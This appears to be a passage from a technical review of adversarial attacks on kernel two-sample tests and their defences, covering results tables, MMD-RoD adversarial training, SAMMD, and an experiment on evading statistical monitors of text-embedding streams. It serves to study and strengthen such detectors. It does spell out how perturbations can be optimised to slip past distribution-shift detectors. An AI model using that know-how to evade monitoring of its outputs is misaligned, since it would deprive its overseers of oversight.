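In each of ten runs, Xu and colleagues trained each test once, then drew 100 new pairs of samples and attacked each pair with full knowledge of the tests. Each sample had 100 points for Blob, 3,000 for HDGM, 5,000 for Higgs and 500 for each of the two image datasets. The attack budget was 0.0314 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for the rest. The table gives the average power before and after the attack. The "Combined" test rejects if any of the six tests rejects.

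| Dataset | MMD-D | MMD-G | C2ST-S | C2ST-L | ME | SCF | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blob | 1.00 → 0.13 | 1.00 → 0.10 | 1.00 → 0.02 | 1.00 → 0.72 | 0.99 → 0.15 | 0.96 → 0.10 | 1.00 → 0.85 |
| HDGM | 1.00 → 0.26 | 1.00 → 0.08 | 1.00 → 0.11 | 1.00 → 0.09 | 1.00 → 0.50 | 0.94 → 0.01 | 1.00 → 0.73 |
| Higgs | 1.00 → 0.03 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.97 → 0.07 | 0.98 → 0.08 | 0.83 → 0.26 | 0.68 → 0.06 | 1.00 → 0.42 |
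| MNIST | 1.00 → 0.09 | 0.90 → 0.10 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.01 | 1.00 → 0.06 | 0.39 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 → 0.19 | 1.00 → 0.28 | 1.00 → 0.11 | 1.00 → 0.12 | 1.00 → 0.08 | 0.03 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.43 |

The deep-kernel test's power fell from 1.00 to between 0.03 and 0.26, and the combined test's to between 0.21 and 0.85. Only the SCF result on CIFAR-10 is uninformative, because SCF had almost no power there before the attack, which left five working tests to attack.

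Whether the budgets are small depends on the dataset. In Blob, P's round clusters have a standard deviation of 0.17 in every direction, while the least stretched of Q's elongated clusters has a standard deviation of 0.10 along its narrow axis. To make that cluster round, a typical point has to move by about 0.05 in each coordinate along that axis, which is the whole budget. So the attacker can come close to erasing the difference between the distributions, much as in the Gaussian example. The HDGM result is stronger evidence of a weakness in the test, because the equivalent movement there is about 0.2, four times the budget, and the deep-kernel test still lost three-quarters of its power.

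The images also changed very little. Xu and colleagues rescaled the pixel values to between −1 and 1. If their budget of 0.0314 applies to the rescaled values, it equals 4/255 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, half the budget that Gao and colleagues used in their main comparison. Attacks on MNIST classifiers have used budgets of up to 0.3. However, Xu and colleagues caution against concluding that two-sample tests are more fragile than classifiers, because test power and classification accuracy measure different things.

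Some of the rejection rates under attack are below the false-alarm rate. On Higgs, MMD-G rejected 4.3 per cent of the time when both samples came from P, but only 0.2 per cent of the time when the second was an attacked sample from Q. The attacked sample resembled the first sample more closely than an unaltered second sample from P would, because the attacker fits the changes to the particular points in the first sample. This suggests that an analyst should be suspicious of an unusually low test statistic, although an attacker who knew this could stop altering the sample earlier.

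On MNIST, the combined test's power under attack rose as the samples grew from 100 to 500 images, but it stayed far below its power without an attack. Larger attack budgets lowered it further. As HDGM grew from 5 to 25 coordinates, the deep-kernel test's power under attack fell from 0.29 to zero, while ME's fell from 0.89 to 0.50 at ten coordinates and then rose to 0.76. Xu and colleagues think they had given ME too little weight in the higher dimensions.

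### False alarms in the combined test

The combined test looks like the most robust of the seven, but part of its power comes from allowing more false alarms. Each of the six individual tests is allowed a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. If they were independent, at least one would give a false alarm about 26 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶).

Xu and colleagues give false-alarm rates for the individual tests but not for the combination. If the tests were independent, as assumed earlier, the combined rate would be 27 per cent on Blob, 26 on HDGM, 23 on Higgs, 13 on MNIST and 4 on CIFAR-10. The rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are lower because most of the tests raised false alarms on images much less often than the permitted 5 per cent. The true combined rates are probably somewhat lower than these estimates, since the six tests use the same data and will often raise false alarms together.

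On MNIST, the combined test's power of 0.21 under attack is not far above the 0.13 that false alarms alone might produce. The usual correction, running each test at a level of 0.05/6 (about 0.008), would lower the combined power with or without an attack, so the table, if anything, overstates how well combining tests works as a defence.

### Attacks on tests the attacker cannot see

A real attacker may not have the analyst's trained kernel. Xu and colleagues simulated this situation on MNIST by building the attack against substitute tests, which used the same formulas as the real tests but were trained separately with different random seeds.

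| Test | Power, attacker knows the test | Power, attacker uses substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| MMD-D | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| MMD-G | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| C2ST-S | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| C2ST-L | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| ME | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| SCF | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Combined | 0.21 | 0.75 |

Secrecy helped the three tests that contain a neural network but did little for the others. A likely reason is that two training runs can produce quite different networks, whereas MMD-G learns only a bandwidth, which will probably be similar in both runs. The deep-kernel test still lost almost half its power, so keeping the kernel secret is only a partial defence.

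The attacker does not need the analyst's exact first sample either. When Xu and colleagues built the attack against one set of real digits and ran the tests with another, the tests still had less power than without an attack.

Attacks transferred less reliably between different kinds of test. An attack on C2ST-S alone also made C2ST-L fail, but MMD-D, MMD-G and ME kept high power against it. When Xu and colleagues left one test out of the ensemble attack, the attack made that test fail in some cases but not others. Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, found a similar gap when detecting changes in a stream of text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text). An attack designed to evade four simpler statistics, including the mean and the covariance, evaded all of them, but an MMD test whose bandwidth matched the scale of the change still detected it.

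The ensemble attack also needs a lot of graphics memory when the samples are large, because it optimises all the points together, and the attacker has to tune the weights for each new dataset. Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter the entire second sample, and leave open whether changing only some of the points would be enough.

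## Defences against an attacker who knows the test

To defend against an attacker who knows how the test works, SAMMD retrains its kernel on every suspect set, so the attacker can't know in advance exactly which kernel the defender will use. MMD-RoD, the defended test from 2022, keeps a single kernel but trains it on attacked data beforehand.

### The attack trial on SAMMD

To get adversarial images past SAMMD, an attacker has to make each image fool the classifier and the whole set pass the test. Gao and colleagues tried this against a ResNet-18 classifier, using projected gradient descent with three different objectives.

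| Objective of the attack | Images that fooled the classifier |
|---|---|
| Raise the classifier's loss (an ordinary attack) | 100% |
| Lower the test criterion | 89.08% |
| Do both at once | 61.34% |

SAMMD still detected the images optimised against it, although Gao and colleagues show the detection rates only in a graph. They conclude that attacking the test also makes the images worse at fooling the classifier.

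The figure of 89.08 per cent is strange, however, because an attack that ignored the classifier fooled it more often than one that targeted it. Unaltered natural images would also pass the test, so it isn't obvious why lowering the criterion should change nine labels in ten. Perhaps this attack started from images that were already adversarial, but Gao and colleagues do not say.

Zhang and colleagues argue that SAMMD is secure because the defender tunes its kernel after the images arrive, so an attacker can only target a version with fixed parameters. They attacked such a version, which applied a Gaussian kernel with a fixed bandwidth to the classifier's features. SAMMD itself could then retune its kernel on the attacked images and detect a difference that the fixed version missed.

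But an attacker can anticipate retraining, because it changes only three numbers in SAMMD and leaves the classifier's features fixed. An attacker who knows the classifier could repeat the defender's retraining after every few steps, or lower the criterion for a whole range of bandwidths at once, though Gao and colleagues tried neither attack.

The attacker's two aims do not necessarily conflict either. Changing an image's label requires a large change in its features, but the distribution of features across the whole set could stay much the same. For example, in a set with equal numbers of cats and dogs, an attacker could give the cats dog-like features and the dogs cat-like ones. Every label would then be wrong, but the overall distribution of features would be roughly unchanged. SAMMD's kernel also compares pixels, so the test could in principle detect the mismatch between images and features,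 but it would probably need far more data. This attack is hypothetical, and a small perturbation budget might not allow it.

### How MMD-RoD works

Ordinary training looks for the kernel with the highest test criterion on clean data. Xu and colleagues instead look for the kernel with the highest criterion after an attack:

max over θ of [ min over Ỹ of Ĵ(X, Ỹ; θ) ].

θ stands for the adjustable parameters of the deep kernel, X is the first sample, and Ỹ is any version of the second sample that the attacker can produce within the budget. Suppose one kernel has a criterion value of 0.6 on clean data and 0.1 under attack, while another has 0.4 and 0.3. Ordinary training would choose the first kernel, and MMD-RoD would choose the second.

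Training alternates between the two sides:

1. Take a batch from each training sample. Xu and colleagues used batches of 100 for images and the whole sample for the other datasets.
2. In the inner step, hold the kernel fixed and alter the second batch, within the budget, to lower the criterion.
3. In the outer step, hold the altered batch fixed and adjust θ slightly to raise the criterion on it.
4. Repeat, attacking the updated kernel each time. Training took 1,000 passes through the data for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for the other datasets.

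Changing the kernel also changes the best attack, but step 3 does not account for this. Xu and colleagues justify the omission with Danskin's theorem. Under suitable conditions, if the altered batch is the worst one possible, the gradient computed on that batch is also the gradient of the worst-case criterion.

The inner step of MMD-RoD's training finds the worst batch only roughly, because it makes a single move of size ε, the whole budget. The attack used for evaluation takes 50 steps. After training, MMD-RoD runs in the same way as the ordinary deep-kernel test.

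### Results for MMD-RoD

The table gives test power for the same datasets, sample sizes and budgets as before. The last two columns show how much MMD-RoD adds to a combination of the six undefended tests.

| Dataset | MMD-RoD, no attack | MMD-RoD, attacked | Six tests, attacked | Six tests and MMD-RoD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blob | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| HDGM | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
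| Higgs | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| MNIST | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.95 |

On the two image datasets, MMD-RoD kept nearly all its power under an attack that had left the ordinary deep kernel test with almost none. False alarms do not explain this result, because when both samples came from the same distribution, MMD-RoD rejected in only 0.2 per cent of MNIST runs and almost never on CIFAR-10.

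On HDGM, MMD-RoD did worse than the ordinary deep kernel both with and without an attack. On Higgs, it raised power under attack from 0.03 to 0.23 but cut power without an attack by almost half.

Training a classifier on adversarial data usually lowers its accuracy on clean data, so Xu and colleagues were surprised that MMD-RoD lost no power on clean images. They suggest that the trade-off may not apply to test power. A simpler possibility is that 500 images are more than enough to tell these distributions apart, in which case the criterion could fall considerably before power dropped below 1.00. Tests with smaller samples might show a loss of power.

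### Why the defence failed on some datasets

Xu and colleagues suggest that power on HDGM and Higgs is low when the test is not attacked because the attacked data used in training is too hard. The attack mixes the points of one distribution with those of the other, which leaves the kernel little to learn from. They attribute the low power under attack to a shortage of training data, since robust classifiers are known to need more data than ordinary ones.

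Another of their experiments, which trained the kernel on an equal mix of clean and attacked data, gives some support to the first explanation. On HDGM, power without an attack went back up to 1.00, but power under attack was still only 0.01. On the image datasets, the mixture lowered power under attack to 0.86 and 0.84. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend training only on attacked data. That makes sense for the images, but the mixture is clearly better on HDGM.

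A shortage of training data is a less convincing explanation on its own. The kernels were trained on 3,000 points from each distribution for HDGM and 5,000 for Higgs, compared with 500 for each image dataset, where the defence worked. HDGM and Higgs may still need more data because the differences between their distributions are subtler, but Xu and colleagues did not vary the amount of training data to test this.

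The attack budget on Blob is large enough to explain the poor result there, but the budget on HDGM is not. A calculation that is not from the paper shows this. One HDGM cluster is centred on 0 in every coordinate and the other on 0.5. Suppose 0.25 is subtracted from every coordinate, and each point is then scored by the product of its first coordinate, its second coordinate and the mean of the other eight. This score averages 0 under P and −0.125 under Q. An attacker who moves every coordinate by up to 0.05 can shift the average by only about 0.07, which leaves a gap of about 0.05. With 3,000 points in each sample, that gap is roughly four standard errors, so a test based on this average would usually still reject. A neural network could in principle learn such a product, so the problem on HDGM seems to be the training.

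Xu and colleagues propose two remedies: more data and friendly adversarial training, which Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues introduced for classifiers in 2020. This method stops the attack soon after the classifier gets the label wrong, so the classifier trains on mildly adversarial data rather than the most damaging data within the budget. A two-sample test doesn't assign labels, but the inner step could stop once the criterion is too low for the test to reject. The inner step would have to use smaller moves than its present single jump of size ε. Xu and colleagues left this for future work.

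### No attack on MMD-RoD alone

Xu and colleagues measured performance under attack using an ensemble attack on all seven tests at once. They report no attack aimed at MMD-RoD alone, and the weights they used make this a serious gap. They split the deep-kernel test's old weight equally between that test and MMD-RoD. This gave MMD-RoD 25/158 of the total weight on HDGM (about 16 per cent) and 5/58 on Blob (about 9 per cent), but only 1/160 on CIFAR-10 and 1/218 on MNIST, the two datasets where it did best.

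The attack uses only the sign of the combined gradient, so a test with a tiny weight may hardly affect the attack's direction. The weights are not directly comparable because the criteria have different scales, and the ordinary deep kernel had lost most of its power on images at weights of only 1/109 and 1/80. MMD-RoD is therefore probably more robust than the ordinary kernel. But an attacker who knew that the analyst was using only MMD-RoD would put all the weight on it, and its power could be much lower than 0.98 or 0.91.

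### Whether the two papers conflict

In 2021, a kernel test withstood an attacker who knew about it. In 2022, small changes to the data defeated six tests, including two based on MMD. These results are compatible because the attackers faced different problems.

The 2021 attacker has to fool both a classifier and the test. The 2022 attacker only has to fool the test, so it can use its whole perturbation budget on the cat and dog images to lower the test criteria.

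The two attacks also have different starting points. The 2021 attacker starts with natural images, which come from the same distribution as the reference set and would pass the test unchanged. SAMMD therefore detects only differences that the attacker introduced, and the attacker can reduce them by making smaller changes and fooling the classifier less often. The 2022 attacker has to hide a difference that already exists between the two distributions.

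Then there is the order of events. The 2022 attacker acts after the analyst has fixed the kernel, whereas SAMMD's defender tunes the kernel after the attacker has finished. For any criterion J,

max over θ of [ min over Ỹ of J ] ≤ min over Ỹ of [ max over θ of J ].

The analyst chooses the kernel before the attack with MMD-RoD and after it with SAMMD. With the same data and the same set of possible kernels, choosing second can only help the analyst. The advantage is smaller in practice, because retraining uses up part of the suspect data and SAMMD can choose only among kernels that differ in three numbers.

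Xu and colleagues did not attack SAMMD, so the papers never test the same defence under the same conditions. Zhou and colleagues report that USAD, a later detector, withstood an attack designed specifically against it.

### An attacker who also targets MMD

In Kaleche's experiments on text embeddings, the kernel is fixed, as in the 2022 setting, but the attacker has a goal besides evading detection, as in the 2021 setting. The attacker must change the shape of a set of 200 embeddings, meaning its clusters and holes, while keeping the defender's statistics close to their normal values.

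In the earlier trial, those statistics were the mean, the covariance, the distances between near neighbours and the kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are. Kaleche then added MMD. The table shows how well each statistic separated attacked sets from normal ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Statistic | Attacker ignores MMD | Attacker also targets MMD |
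|---|---|---|
| MMD, matched bandwidth | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Covariance | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Near-neighbour distances | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Kurtosis | 0.61 | 0.53 |

Targeting MMD did not help the attacker. The covariance check, which had mostly missed the first version of the attack, easily detected this one. Kaleche suggests that an attacker may be unable to match all these statistics while still changing the shape, at least with the computing effort used, but cautions that the experiment tried only one optimiser at one compute budget.

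The covariance result supports that caution. The attacker was still trying to match the covariance and had nearly done so before, so the optimiser may simply have handled the longer list of aims badly. The defender also benefited from a bandwidth matched to the scale of the change. MMD with the usual bandwidth, the median distance between points, scored just 0.60 against a simpler attack that preserved only the mean and covariance.
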